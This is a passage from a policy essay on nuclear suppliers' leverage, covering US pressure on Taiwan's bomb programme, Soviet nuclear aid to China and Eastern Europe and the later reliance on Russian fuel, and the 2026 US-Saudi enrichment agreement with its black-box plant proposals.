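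### Taiwan gives way, again and again

Taiwan's research reactor was the same Canadian model as CIRUS, according to FAS's *Taiwan*. It began operating in April 1973 at the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, next to the Chungshan Institute, a military research centre. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes a November 1972 estimate in which American intelligence analysts expected the reactor to produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. They thought Taiwan wanted the ability to make a bomb but would hesitate to build or test one, partly because it relied on the United States for its security.

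In 1973 American officials discovered that Taiwan had approached Belgian and French companies about a reprocessing plant. The officials warned Taiwan that nuclear cooperation was at risk, and its foreign minister assured them that the government had "definitely dropped" the idea. By 1976 there was new evidence of talks with European firms. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo, Taiwan's leader, then publicly promised to stay out of reprocessing, but within months the institute was again in touch with a Dutch company.

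An inspector also found an exit from the reactor's fuel pond that the IAEA was not monitoring. The Carter administration stopped relying on promises about particular projects, and in March 1977 it asked Taiwan to change the whole direction of its nuclear research. Its main demands, as Burr lists them, were that Taiwan should:

- place all present and future nuclear facilities under its cooperation agreement with the United States, whoever had supplied them;
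- end all work leading to material usable in weapons, including enrichment and heavy water production;
- suspend the research reactor;
- send its plutonium to the United States;
- avoid anything else that Washington judged useful for making a nuclear explosive.

Chiang accepted in April. Taiwan closed the laboratory where it could have separated small amounts of plutonium, ended the reprocessing deal and stopped the reactor. The official explanation was routine maintenance, and only a few people at the institute knew the real reason. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997), the separated plutonium that Washington wanted back included a small amount it had supplied for experiments.

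In 1978, American experts suspected a secret enrichment programme at the Chungshan Institute. The State Department asked for assurances that nobody would work on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water production anywhere in Taiwan "or abroad". Chiang complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", but gave them.

The United States also made it harder for Taiwan to escape these terms by buying elsewhere. When West German companies wanted to supply parts for Taiwan's reactors in 1980, American officials drafted conditions under which Taiwan's promises to the United States would also cover the German goods. Iran had faced no such conditions when it bought its reactors from West Germany and France.

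Removing the used fuel took much longer than getting the promises. The State Department's *Chronology of TRR Conversion/Spent Fuel Return Program* records that in April 1978 Canada agreed to pay for transporting 470 fuel elements. The written understanding with Taiwan followed only in June 1982. By then the reactor was running again and discharging 180 rods a year. *Taiwan Research Reactor TRR Spent Fuel* (Negroponte, 1986) reported about 2,000 rods in storage.

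### The shutdown of 1988

The United States moved its diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing in January 1979, and its defence treaty with Taiwan ended a year later. The month recognition changed, a senior Taiwanese official argued for nuclear weapons in a discussion reported by the American embassy, saying "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer".

The secret work eventually resumed. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, General Hau Pei-tsun ordered the nuclear institute in 1985 to be ready to produce weapons within three to six months of a decision to do so. Taiwan's military did not think it could hold out against a Chinese attack for longer than that. The scientists relied on computer simulations and tests of conventional explosives, because a nuclear test on a small island would have been impossible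 to hide.

American officials knew about the work from Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director. Chang had trained at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and earned a doctorate at the University of Tennessee. He recalled that the students Taiwan sent to America knew they were there to learn weapons skills. Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* reports that the CIA first approached Chang at Oak Ridge. He became an informant in 1984. Training foreign engineers had helped Taiwan's weapons programme, but it had also put the CIA in contact with a future informant.

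In January 1988 the CIA flew Chang out of Taiwan. In the BBC's *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis*, Chang says the United States already had the evidence and needed someone to confirm it. Chiang died a few days after Chang left, and Washington pressed Lee Teng-hui, the new president, to end the programme. American officials feared that Hau might otherwise take power and order the bomb built. Taiwan agreed within a month to end the programme.

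Accounts differ on how far Taiwan had got. Burr describes a hot cell facility that had not yet separated any plutonium. The Institute for Science and International Security describes a fairly large separation plant under construction, which workers filled with 50 truckloads of concrete. Taiwan also had to close the research reactor for good. American teams oversaw the removal of its heavy water and used fuel, though shipping most of the fuel took more than a year.

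Destroying the equipment and removing the material ended the programme, after early promises, which were easy to make, had failed to do so. Washington began asking for these steps in 1977 but did not complete them until after 1988.

### Why the same threat worked differently

The four episodes differ in several ways that could affect a supplier's leverage.

| Episode | Electricity at stake | Other suppliers | US military protection | What Washington knew | Result |
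|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1978–82 | Less than 2 percent of national capacity | France, and later China and Russia | None | It had no warning of the 1974 test | India refused |
| South Korea, 1975–76 | None yet, but large plans | Canada, which supported the US demand | Defence treaty and troops | It found the project before construction | South Korea cancelled the plant |
| Taiwan, 1976–78 | None until the first power reactor opened in 1978 | European firms, under US pressure | Defence treaty | It had inspections and intelligence sources | Taiwan stopped, then resumed |
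| Taiwan, 1988 | Roughly half in the mid-1980s | Few | Arms sales, but no treaty | It had an informant in the programme | Taiwan dismantled the programme |

South Korea and Taiwan made their early concessions before either had a working power reactor, so electricity supply cannot explain them. Both stood to lose planned reactors that they could not easily finance or buy without American help. By 1988 Taiwan would also have risked its existing power supply. Tarapur mattered to the region around Bombay, but India as a whole could have managed without it.

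India also found another supplier each time. France did not want to help India make bombs, but it was willing to fuel a plant already under inspection. South Korea gave up its reprocessing plant even though it had a French seller. Another supplier for one item was therefore not enough when the United States could withhold so much else.

Washington's demands matter as much as its threats. It wanted South Korea to cancel a contract and, later, to stop a programme still at an early stage. After 1978 it asked India to open every nuclear site to inspectors. India had already tested a device and had a hostile, nuclear-armed China on its border, so its *D*, what it stood to lose by giving way, was very high. Early intelligence lets a supplier make its demand before the buyer has built much and before the buyer's leaders have staked their reputations on a successful test.

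The clearest difference between India and the other two is that Taiwan and South Korea had American military protection. Burr notes that Washington lacked the power to redirect India's and Pakistan's programmes but had more influence over Taiwan as its "strategic protector". Washington could send its own inspectors into Taiwanese laboratories, which India would never have accepted.

Four episodes cannot show how much each factor contributed, because most of them occurred together. A country under American protection also tended to buy American reactors, lack other suppliers and let American officials see what it was doing.

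### Do threats work before anyone makes them?

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that sanctions work mainly by deterrence, which is hard to see in open confrontations, because leaders consider the likely penalties before they start a weapons programme. After Congress made the penalties credible in the late 1970s, governments that depended heavily on the United States did not start programmes. The governments that did were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose, so the sanctions Washington then imposed on them usually failed.

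South Korea and Taiwan fit the argument because both had started weapons programmes before the new laws, when they had less reason to expect punishment. Miller also tested the argument on data for countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, measuring vulnerability by economic and security dependence on the United States. *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's later book, reports the book's finding that sanctions against weapons programmes already under way succeeded in three of 22 cases. On Miller's account, successful deterrence should produce such a low rate.

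The effect of the new American laws is hard to measure because deterred programmes leave little evidence, and because the NPT and the exporters' group began operating in the same decade. Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, accepts that Miller's statistics allow for whether each country had joined the treaty. But he points out that the treaty may also have changed the behaviour of countries outside it, an effect that would be hard to separate from that of the laws.

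A more basic objection is that American protection, rather than the fear of losing trade, kept these countries from building bombs. Miller's measure of dependence includes American troops and military aid, so the countries it rates as most vulnerable to sanctions are often ones the United States defends, which therefore have less need of a bomb.

The timing of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes supports the objection. South Korea began its programme after American troops left, and Taiwan's interest grew as Washington moved closer to Beijing. But doubts about American protection do not explain why the programmes stopped. Taiwan gave up its programme in 1988 even though it had no defence treaty and, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, did not fully trust the United States to guarantee its survival. If it had refused, it would have lost reactor fuel, military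 imports and its closest partner.

Protection can thus restrain a government both by reducing its wish for a bomb and by giving the protector something to withdraw. The threat of withdrawal is a form of sanction, so it fits Miller's theory, but it depends little on nuclear trade. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in Saunders and colleagues, adds that Taiwan may have believed the earlier American threats and continued anyway because it feared that Washington would abandon it regardless. If so, a firmer promise of protection would have done more to change its mind than a stronger threat to stop fuel.

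The United States never threatened South Korea or Taiwan with the loss of reactor fuel alone. It came closest to making such a threat with India, which had no American protection to lose, and India found another supplier.

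## Soviet help to China and Eastern Europe after the alliances ended

The Soviet Union shared nuclear technology with two sets of allies and later lost both. It gave China factories for making bomb material and sent specialists to teach their use. China broke with Moscow around 1960 and tested an atomic bomb in 1964. Moscow also sold its East European allies reactors that needed new fuel every year. The Warsaw Pact, its military alliance with them, dissolved in 1991, but power stations in the region kept buying Russian fuel for three more decades.

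### From a research reactor to a bomb programme

Soviet help to China began with civil research. In April 1954 the minister in charge of the nuclear industry and Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who had led the Soviet bomb project, proposed giving China a small reactor and a particle accelerator. They saw the offer as an answer to American nuclear help for Western Europe, as Ichikawa shows in *Reconsidering “Eternal Brotherhood”* (2019). They calculated that the equipment could make no more than 5 grams of plutonium a day. Even at that rate, China would have needed over four years to make enough for one bomb.

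Mao Zedong wanted nuclear weapons from the start, and he asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev for help with them when Khrushchev visited Beijing in October 1954. Khrushchev replied that Soviet protection made a Chinese bomb unnecessary, but he offered a research reactor. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, argue from Chinese and Russian archives that Khrushchev agreed to help because he needed Mao's support in the power struggle after Stalin's death. On 15 January 1955 the Chinese leadership secretly approved a weapons programme. Two days later Moscow publicly offered peaceful nuclear aid to China and several East European countries.

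In an agreement that April, the Soviet Union promised China a heavy-water research reactor, fuel for it, an accelerator and training. The reactor started up near Beijing in June 1958. Chinese physicists also worked at the joint institute in Dubna, outside Moscow, which the socialist countries founded in 1956. China paid a fifth of its costs. Evgeny Vorobyev, a close aide of Kurchatov, led the Soviet team at Beijing's physics institute from May 1957. The Beijing institute had about 60 nuclear specialists when he arrived and about 6,000 when he left two and a half years later.

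Soviet nuclear aid to China stopped being purely civil on 15 October 1957, when Khrushchev signed an accord on defence technology. By Shen and Xia's account, he did so in return for Mao's prompt support after he defeated an attempt by rivals to remove him. The Soviet Union promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, uranium gas to start the enrichment plant, sample missiles and help in designing a test site. No Western supplier offered Iran or India anything comparable, so China's bomb is weak evidence of where an ordinary reactor sale leads.

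Estimates of how many Soviet nuclear specialists went to China range from 640 in Russian sources to more than 1,000 in a Chinese vice minister's recollection. In the summer of 1958, Soviet bomb designers lectured in China on assembling and detonating a weapon. Moscow let them discuss only a 1951 design and refused a proposal to share a newer one.

### The cut-off of 1959 and 1960

In August 1958 China began shelling Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. Khrushchev feared that Mao would drag him into a war with the United States. He was also angry that the Chinese had kept an American Sidewinder missile, which had landed in China without exploding, for months before giving it to the Soviet Union with a crucial sensor missing.

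Soviet officials then found reasons not to deliver the model bomb. They asked for a special storeroom, rejected the one the Chinese built, and eventually approved an improved version. According to a Russian oral history, the model and its documents sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year while nobody gave the order to send them. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote that it was suspending delivery to avoid endangering test-ban talks with the United States and Britain, and proposed to reconsider in two years.

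Khrushchev meant the suspension as a warning, and other military aid continued for a time. But the Chinese resolved to build the bomb alone and code-named the project 596, after the year and month of the refusal. In the summer of 1960 Moscow recalled its nuclear specialists, who took important blueprints with them. The last of them left by 23 August.

Moscow's leverage failed even though China still needed most of what the Soviet Union had promised and no other country would have supplied it. In the earlier notation, *V* was high and *A* close to zero, but Mao wanted an independent bomb so badly that *D*, the loss from giving it up, was higher still. Moscow also never stated clearly what China could do to get the model bomb. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the refusal a "blunder" because it came too late to stop the project and left Moscow with no leverage.

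The aid did win Moscow support while it lasted. The Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* notes that until the late 1950s China publicly backed Soviet disarmament proposals, even as it worked on its own bomb. Mao gave up very little by doing so. When Moscow asked in 1959 for China's views on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, the Chinese replied curtly that they expected the Soviet Union to deliver the equipment it had promised.

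### What China finished alone

The Soviet Union had agreed to help with 30 industrial projects. By September 1960 nine were complete, and another nine had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. The most important project was the enrichment plant at Lanzhou, in north-western China. Ichikawa quotes the official Chinese history, which describes the plant as basically complete when the aid stopped. Workers had only dug and poured the foundations for the plutonium reactor, and no decision had been made on the reprocessing plant. China therefore built its first bomb with enriched uranium.

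The "basically complete" equipment was not ready to run. China had received Soviet machines for enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers that lighter atoms cross slightly faster. But a study by the Chinese scholars Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng, cited by Shen and Xia, found that Moscow had not transferred the advanced technology for the diffusion plant or its barriers. Chinese engineers also had to design and equip a plant for nuclear fuel elements. Some teams pieced together shredded Soviet documents for clues, according to The China Project's *The story of China’s first atomic bomb*.

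Lanzhou began producing 90 percent enriched uranium on 14 January 1964, according to *The History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in China*. China tested an atomic bomb on 16 October and a hydrogen bomb less than three years later. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) describes the hydrogen bomb as Chinese work done without foreign help.

Soviet officials and scientists claimed that their country's aid saved China at least 15 years. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects that figure and credits steady political support and good management. It cites Liu and Liu's conclusion that China was still on course for a test in 1964 or 1965 after the Soviets left. But by then China already had the Lanzhou plant, a research reactor and thousands of trained people, so this does not prove that it could have done without Soviet aid. Shen and Xia argue more convincingly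 that China could not have tested a bomb as early as 1964 without the Soviet agreements.

How much the withdrawal delayed China is just as uncertain. Shen and Xia think it may have slowed China considerably, while Space Daily's *60 Years Since Launch of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program* holds that by 1960 the withdrawal could no longer make a serious difference. In July 1959, just after the Soviet refusal, Chinese leaders allowed eight years to build the bomb, but they needed just over five.

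Under agreements from the 1990s, Russia returned to Lanzhou as a seller and helped China install gas centrifuges on the site of the old diffusion plant, according to FAS. *Rosatom advances nuclear projects abroad* (Digges, 2026) reports that Rosatom was still bringing new reactors towards operation in China in 2026. By then China had its own reactor industry and a large nuclear arsenal, so it could buy from Russia without depending on it.

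### The East European reactors

The Soviet Union kept enrichment and reprocessing on its own territory when it equipped its European allies. Ichikawa writes that it helped them establish 12 research and training centres with reactors over 10 to 15 years from the mid-1950s. Most of the power stations that followed used the VVER, a Soviet reactor that runs on low-enriched uranium and ordinary water. The Soviet Union supplied the finished fuel and for many years took it back after use, with the plutonium still in it. Russia later made the return of spent fuel a condition of its contract for Bushehr.

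Finland, which was neutral, bought two VVERs on similar terms and sent used fuel to Russia until 1996. Under these terms, the buyers did not have to enrich uranium or dispose of the most dangerous waste, and Moscow could be fairly sure that nobody was collecting plutonium.

Of the 101 reactors operating in the European Union, 19 are VVERs, according to CATF's *Diversifying nuclear energy supply chains* (2025). They are in the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary, Bulgaria and Finland. Nuclear plants generate roughly 40 to 60 percent of the electricity in the first four, all former Warsaw Pact countries. Ukraine, once part of the Soviet Union, has another 15 VVERs. Six of them are at the Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russian troops have occupied since March 2022.

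Russian fuel assemblies are harder to replace than Russian enriched uranium. Enriched uranium is much the same whoever makes it, but reactors burn it in assemblies, which are bundles of thin metal rods packed with uranium pellets. Assemblies for Soviet-designed VVER reactors are hexagonal, while those for most Western reactors are square. A new supplier has to design an assembly that fits, show that it is safe to use alongside the Russian ones already in the core, and get a licence from each country's regulator.

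For a long time, few companies thought the fuel market worth entering. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Dependency is not just about gas and oil*, the Czech plant at Temelín opened with Westinghouse fuel and used it for about a decade before its owner switched to TVEL, Rosatom's fuel subsidiary. Finland's plant at Loviisa also bought some British-designed fuel in the 2000s and then returned to Russian supply. Both operators voluntarily became more dependent on Russia over a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed.

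### Changing fuel after 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made operators look for other suppliers. Their progress has varied widely.

| Country | VVERs | Steps towards other fuel | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 9 outside Zaporizhzhia | Tested Westinghouse fuel from 2005; licensed it for the smaller reactors in 1.5 years | Plans to use only Westinghouse fuel by 2028 |
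| Bulgaria | 2 | Loaded Westinghouse fuel in May 2024 | Half the core of one reactor is Westinghouse fuel; tests planned in the other |
| Finland | 2 | Loaded Westinghouse fuel in August 2024 | New fuel in use in one reactor |
| Czech Republic | 6 | Opened a tender in 2018; received new fuel for both plants in 2025 | Licensing under way; Dukovany began the year on Russian fuel |
| Slovakia | 5 | Signed contracts with Western suppliers | Expects to finish licensing in 2026 or 2027 |
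| Hungary | 4 | Signed with Westinghouse in November 2025 | Expects French fuel from 2027 and American fuel from 2028 |

Ukraine's speed owes much to earlier work. Its officials told a Westinghouse customer forum that they began licensing fuel for their smaller VVERs in 2022 and received the first load for the Rivne plant in September 2023. Ukrainian engineers had been testing Westinghouse fuel in their larger reactors since 2005. In 2012 they found damaged assemblies, which Westinghouse had to redesign. The Czech operator ČEZ, which already knew Westinghouse and whose country was not at war, took seven years from its tender to the first deliveries.

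The operators also stockpiled Russian fuel, which made the plants less vulnerable to a Russian cut-off, at least for a few years. EU imports of Russian nuclear fuel rose from 314 tonnes to 573 tonnes in 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *Does record-breaking uranium imports from Russia reveal Europe's continued energy vulnerability?*.

By the end of 2025, every EU operator of a VVER had a contract with a non-Russian fuel supplier, according to the annual report of the Euratom Supply Agency, which oversees the EU's nuclear fuel supply (World Nuclear News, *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*). Moving from a contract to a full core of the new fuel will take time, and some of that fuel will be partly Russian. The French company Framatome has worked on its own VVER fuel design since 2018, and in April 2026 it signed a development contract with the Czech, Finnish, Hungarian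 and Slovak operators (Dalton, *Framatome Signs VVER Nuclear Fuel Development Agreement With Four European Utilities*, 2026). Until that design is ready, Framatome plans to make Russian-designed assemblies under licence from TVEL at Lingen in north-western Germany.

The state of Lower Saxony approved the Lingen plan on 22 July 2026, despite about 11,000 objections and warnings about espionage and sabotage. The state restricted the access of Rosatom's staff and ordered inspections of the Russian equipment. Dmitry Gorchakov, a nuclear expert at the environmental group Bellona, fears that the licence will slow Framatome's work on its own design and prolong Rosatom's hold on the market (Digges 2026, *Russian nuclear ties persist in the West*). The German environmental group BUND has sued to overturn the approval.

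### Why Europe did not sanction Rosatom

The EU has restricted imports of Russian coal, oil and gas, but as of September 2026 it had never sanctioned Russia's nuclear sector (Mukhina, *EU has never sanctioned Russia's nuclear sector*, 2026). That included Rosatom, even though the company had taken over the captured Zaporizhzhia plant. The lack of sanctions also affected the German nuclear fuel plant at Lingen, where the authorities argued that they had no legal basis for refusing to let it work with Rosatom (The Moscow Times, *German Nuclear Fuel Plant Cleared to Work With Russia's Rosatom*, 2026).

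EU sanctions need the consent of every member state, and Hungary and Slovakia have been the most opposed to cutting ties with Rosatom. Nuclear fuel accounted for only €700 million of the €22 billion that EU countries paid Russia for energy in 2024, according to Lenta.ua's *EU does not want to give up Russian nuclear technology*, which summarises a Financial Times report. A ban would also have cost Moscow fairly little, while a reactor without licensed fuel would eventually have had to stop.

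Hungary's ties to Rosatom go beyond fuel. The company offers to build a plant, arrange a Russian state loan, train the staff, and supply fuel and maintenance for decades. In 2014 Hungary agreed to buy two new reactors for its Paks plant with a loan of up to €10 billion, which would cover 80 percent of the cost, according to World Energy. This model makes Russia a creditor as well as a supplier, although a lender with billions at stake also has reason to stay on good terms with the borrower.

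EU purchases of Russian enrichment rose from 2.45 million separative work units (the industry's measure of enrichment effort) in 2024 to 2.735 million in 2025, according to S&P Global. Russia's share of the market, which had been 37 percent in 2023, still slipped from 23.6 percent in 2024 to 22.6 percent in 2025 because European enrichers expanded faster. The Russian newspaper Izvestia reported that EU purchases of Russian enriched uranium reached €163.5 million in the first four months of 2026, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Deliveries are irregular, so four months do not establish a trend.

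According to Izvestia, the European Commission was preparing restrictions on Russian nuclear fuel in early December 2026 but had not adopted any. Gorchakov argues that only firm limits will end European purchases, because Western companies will not invest in new plants while cheaper Russian supply might return.

### America's Russian uranium

The United States has no VVERs, but it bought more enrichment from Russia in 2025 than the EU did. Russia supplied 3.284 million separative work units, about 26 percent of what American reactor operators purchased. It was their largest source, ahead of enrichment plants in the United States.

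A disarmament agreement created much of this dependence. From 1993 to 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from Soviet weapons, enough for thousands of warheads, and sold it as reactor fuel, which for a time generated about a tenth of American electricity. The programme gave American utilities a cheap foreign supply, and the last American-owned commercial enrichment plant closed in 2013.

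Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in 2024, but allowed waivers until the end of 2027 for buyers with no other viable source. In November 2024, Russia announced its own restrictions on sales to the United States, also with exceptions. Both governments let much of the trade continue. American utilities needed the fuel, and Rosatom would have had trouble finding another customer of that size.

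### Revenue, immunity or influence?

On one reading, Moscow got money but little obedience from its nuclear customers. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Bulgaria and Slovakia joined NATO between 1999 and 2004 while operating Soviet-built reactors. In 2021 the Czech government excluded Rosatom from a tender for a new reactor, although all six Czech reactors were running on Russian fuel. A Finnish company cancelled a Rosatom reactor project in May 2022. Finland joined NATO in April 2023, 16 months before the Loviisa plant loaded its new Westinghouse fuel.

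Russia does not appear to have withheld fuel from any EU reactor to press a political demand. In the spring of 2022 it cut off gas to Bulgaria and Finland in a dispute over payment in roubles, but kept supplying both with nuclear fuel. Perhaps it saw little point in threatening to withhold fuel when stockpiles could keep the reactors running for a year or more. It also had to reassure other foreign customers, since buyers of nuclear technology commit to a supplier for decades.

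On the other reading, immunity from sanctions was a valuable concession, and Moscow had the leverage to get it without threatening anyone. European governments that wanted to punish Russia did not sanction one of its main state companies because they feared losing nuclear fuel. Slovakia even let a Russian aircraft deliver some in March 2022, days after the EU had closed its airspace to Russian planes.

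That leverage was limited, however. The exemption protected the trade, but the same governments still armed Ukraine and sanctioned Russian oil. The leverage has also begun to weaken as the new fuel arrives.

Hungary is the best candidate for a country where supplying nuclear fuel gave Russia wider influence, since its government opposed EU measures against Russia well beyond the nuclear sector. Around the time it agreed to buy American nuclear fuel in November 2025, it also won an exemption from American energy sanctions on Russia, according to the Hungarian government news service cited in World Nuclear News' *Westinghouse to supply fuel to Hungary’s Paks nuclear plant*. But Finland and the Czech Republic depended just as heavily on Russian fuel assemblies in 2022 and took a hard line against Moscow. Hungary's oil and gas imports, its Russian loan and its leaders' politics probably explain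 why it acted differently better than its reactor fuel does.

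## Keeping the sensitive plant in the supplier's hands: Saudi Arabia

A supplier can sell what a technology produces without sharing the technology. The Soviet Union did this when it sold reactor fuel to Eastern Europe and kept its enrichment plants at home. The Shah's investment in Eurodif was a similar bargain, but Iran never received any of the uranium, which helps to explain why some buyers want a plant in their own countries.

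A black-box plant stands in the recipient's territory, but only the supplier's staff may see or run its sensitive technology. This compromise gives the recipient a local source of fuel, while the supplier keeps the know-how and can withdraw the operators. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), the United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons, in a black box or otherwise. It may eventually make such a transfer to Saudi Arabia under a Section 123 agreement that the two countries signed in July 2026.

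### What the two governments signed

Saudi Arabia has no power reactors. It plans to build two large ones near its borders with Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and it has said since 2023 that it also wants to make nuclear fuel for its own use and for export. The commercial case is weak. A joint report by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency found that the country's uranium deposits would be "severely uneconomic" to mine. Other governments have another reason to suspect the plan, because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible".

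The talks took more than a decade, mainly because Riyadh refused to renounce enrichment and reprocessing as the Emirates had done. According to an article in War on the Rocks, it was hard to persuade the Saudis to accept restrictions that other American partners did not face. The Shah had complained of much the same treatment. Some form of enrichment was already under discussion under President Biden as part of a package in which Saudi Arabia would recognise Israel, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

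President Trump sent the 30-year agreement to Congress on 24 August, along with a separate safeguards agreement, the unclassified proliferation assessment and two classified side letters. Under the published text, uranium covered by the agreement "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing" after a two-year joint study, so the text itself does not give Saudi Arabia permission to enrich. The study begins once the agreement takes effect and will cover proliferation risks as well as costs. Any development or demonstration of enrichment technology for the study will take place in the United States. The two governments would then have to negotiate separate arrangements for a plant.

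Such a plant would be allowed to enrich uranium to at most 5 percent. The two governments could raise the limit to 20 percent after a second study, on fuel for certain advanced reactors. It matters a great deal who controls the plant, because these limits restrict only how the operators run it, and the same centrifuges could enrich uranium to weapons grade. Fuelling one large reactor takes more than 100,000 separative work units a year, while making enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb takes about 5,000. A plant that could fuel a single reactor could therefore make enough for about 20 bombs a year once its operators had rearranged the centrifuges.

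The safeguards agreement takes the place of an Additional Protocol, which Saudi officials have resisted partly because they say it could let non-Muslims into holy sites. IAEA inspectors would carry it out, and the agency's board must approve it before any nuclear cooperation begins. Inspectors would have to give 24 hours' notice to enter sites where the two countries work together, or two hours if they were already there. The Arms Control Association reads the agreement as giving them much less access elsewhere.

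| What inspectors may do | Additional Protocol | Saudi safeguards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Make short-notice visits to declared sites | Yes | Only at covered sites |
| Visit places the government has not declared | Yes | No; the two governments would consult the IAEA |
| Visit centrifuge workshops that hold no nuclear material | Yes | No |
| Visit uranium mines and mills | Yes | No |
| Take environmental samples | At single sites and across wide areas | At covered sites |

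Saudi Arabia's standard safeguards agreement with the IAEA would still cover nuclear material throughout the country. But inspectors with only standard powers can miss an undeclared programme, as Iran's 17 years of secret centrifuge work showed.

The agreement also commits Saudi Arabia to working with "qualified suppliers" on reactors, fuel and the rest of the fuel cycle. A company qualifies if it has, or has applied for, a licence from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or if it has funding or authorisation from the Department of Energy. The two governments may add any other company in writing, so the published clause favours American firms without excluding foreign ones.

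### What only the press has reported

The published documents do not mention a black-box plant. According to press reports, the United States would build and operate one in Saudi Arabia if the study favours enrichment. The Wall Street Journal also reported that if it does not, Riyadh could enrich uranium by itself or with another supplier after ten years. Both terms may be in the side letters, but only the two governments and Congress can check.

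Reports differ on how exclusive the agreement would be. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress for review* (2026), an article from The New York Times, describes an agreement that would largely shut out foreign competitors. But according to a later Arms Control Association brief, reporting on one side letter suggests that Saudi Arabia may use foreign companies if they offer better terms. Such an exception would remove most of the exclusivity, since Russian and South Korean reactors are likely to be cheaper than American ones.

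American officials have played down the prospect of enrichment. Trump wrote that there would be none. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said there was no reason to bring it to Saudi Arabia in the near term, because "they don't even have a nuclear reactor yet". Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, finds it hard to imagine that the study would conclude otherwise for now, and suggests that the agreement may only postpone the question. If the reported ten-year clause exists, a finding against enrichment would delay it without ruling it out.

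### How American control could fail

Information could leak before anyone built a plant. American experts would have to explain something about the technology to their Saudi colleagues during the joint study. Later, the Saudi nuclear regulator might need details of the plant to license it, and the government would need other details for its declarations to the IAEA. According to the American assessment, Saudi Arabia lacks comprehensive controls on exports and dual-use goods, which would make it harder to stop the information from spreading further.

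An article in the Washington Examiner (2026) compares the risk of leakage with A. Q. Khan's theft of centrifuge designs in the Netherlands. But Khan worked inside the European programme and could copy drawings, which a strict black-box rule would prevent. Scraps of information from a study or a licence application would be much less useful than drawings. Libya bought centrifuge parts and still could not build a working plant. Leakage would help Saudi Arabia most if its engineers were already working on their own centrifuges in workshops that the new safeguards agreement did not allow inspectors to visit.

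If relations broke down, the Saudi government could also seize the plant. The Washington Examiner article points out that Saudi Arabia nationalised the American-owned oil company Aramco, a takeover it completed in 1980. The comparison is loose, because the Saudis bought the company in stages and kept American staff. That was closer to the gradual shift in bargaining power that Vernon described than to a sudden seizure. But Saudi Arabia took over Aramco while staying on good terms with Washington, so it could presumably take over a uranium plant during a quarrel.

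Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement* (2024) describes what American control might require: only Americans would operate the plant, and no Saudis could enter. The United States might station troops nearby to deter a takeover, and engineers might install a way to shut the plant down remotely or disable it in secret. In a 2026 brief, the FDD, a Washington research institute that favours a hard line on enrichment, warns that a future president might have to destroy the plant to keep it out of Saudi hands.

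The legal right to demand everything back would be little help. *What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean*, a collection of expert views from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, includes the argument that it is unrealistic to expect a country that broke the agreement to comply. That country might struggle to run the centrifuges without American operators and spare parts, but it could still take the machines apart to study them, and it would have any enriched uranium on the site.

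War is a more immediate danger. Iran's recent retaliation against the United States mostly targeted Gulf states, and an American-run uranium plant in one of them would be an obvious target. Even if nothing hit the plant, its operators might have to leave, as most of the Russian staff at Bushehr did in 2026. A small crew can look after an idle power reactor, but a black-box plant without its foreign staff would depend on Saudi guards to keep other Saudis out.

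American control could end without any breach of the agreement once the reported ten-year wait is over. If Saudi Arabia then enriched its own uranium in centrifuges from another source, the standard American consent right would not apply, and presumably the new safeguards agreement would not either.

### Black-box plants between allies

Enrichment companies already use black-box arrangements. A joint venture between the European company Urenco and the French company Orano makes and installs the centrifuges at France's current enrichment plant, which replaced Eurodif's, and at Urenco's plant in New Mexico. The plants' operators run the machines but do not learn how to design or manufacture them.

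These plants show that a company can sell centrifuges while protecting its designs, but none has operated through a political break between supplier and host. France and the United States already had nuclear weapons and enrichment technology, so neither had a military reason to steal the machines or seize a plant. The secrecy mainly protects a commercial advantage and keeps the designs from reaching other countries. The Saudi government itself might want the technology, and its leader has talked publicly about building a bomb.

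Russia's centrifuge sales to China, which began in the 1990s, are a somewhat harder test because the two countries had been enemies. By most accounts, Russia delivered finished machines without teaching China to make them. China has since built large plants with its own centrifuges, and outsiders cannot tell how much its engineers learned from the Russian ones. But China had had nuclear weapons since 1964, so a leak would not have created a new nuclear-armed state.

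It is also unclear whose enrichment technology an American black box would use. The centrifuges in New Mexico are European, and the United States could not send that technology to Saudi Arabia without the consent of European governments. FPRI's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) argues that American industry is poorly equipped to supply the technology Riyadh wants. The joint study may consider designs that still need development in the United States, so even a favourable result might not lead to a plant for many years.

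### The case for American involvement

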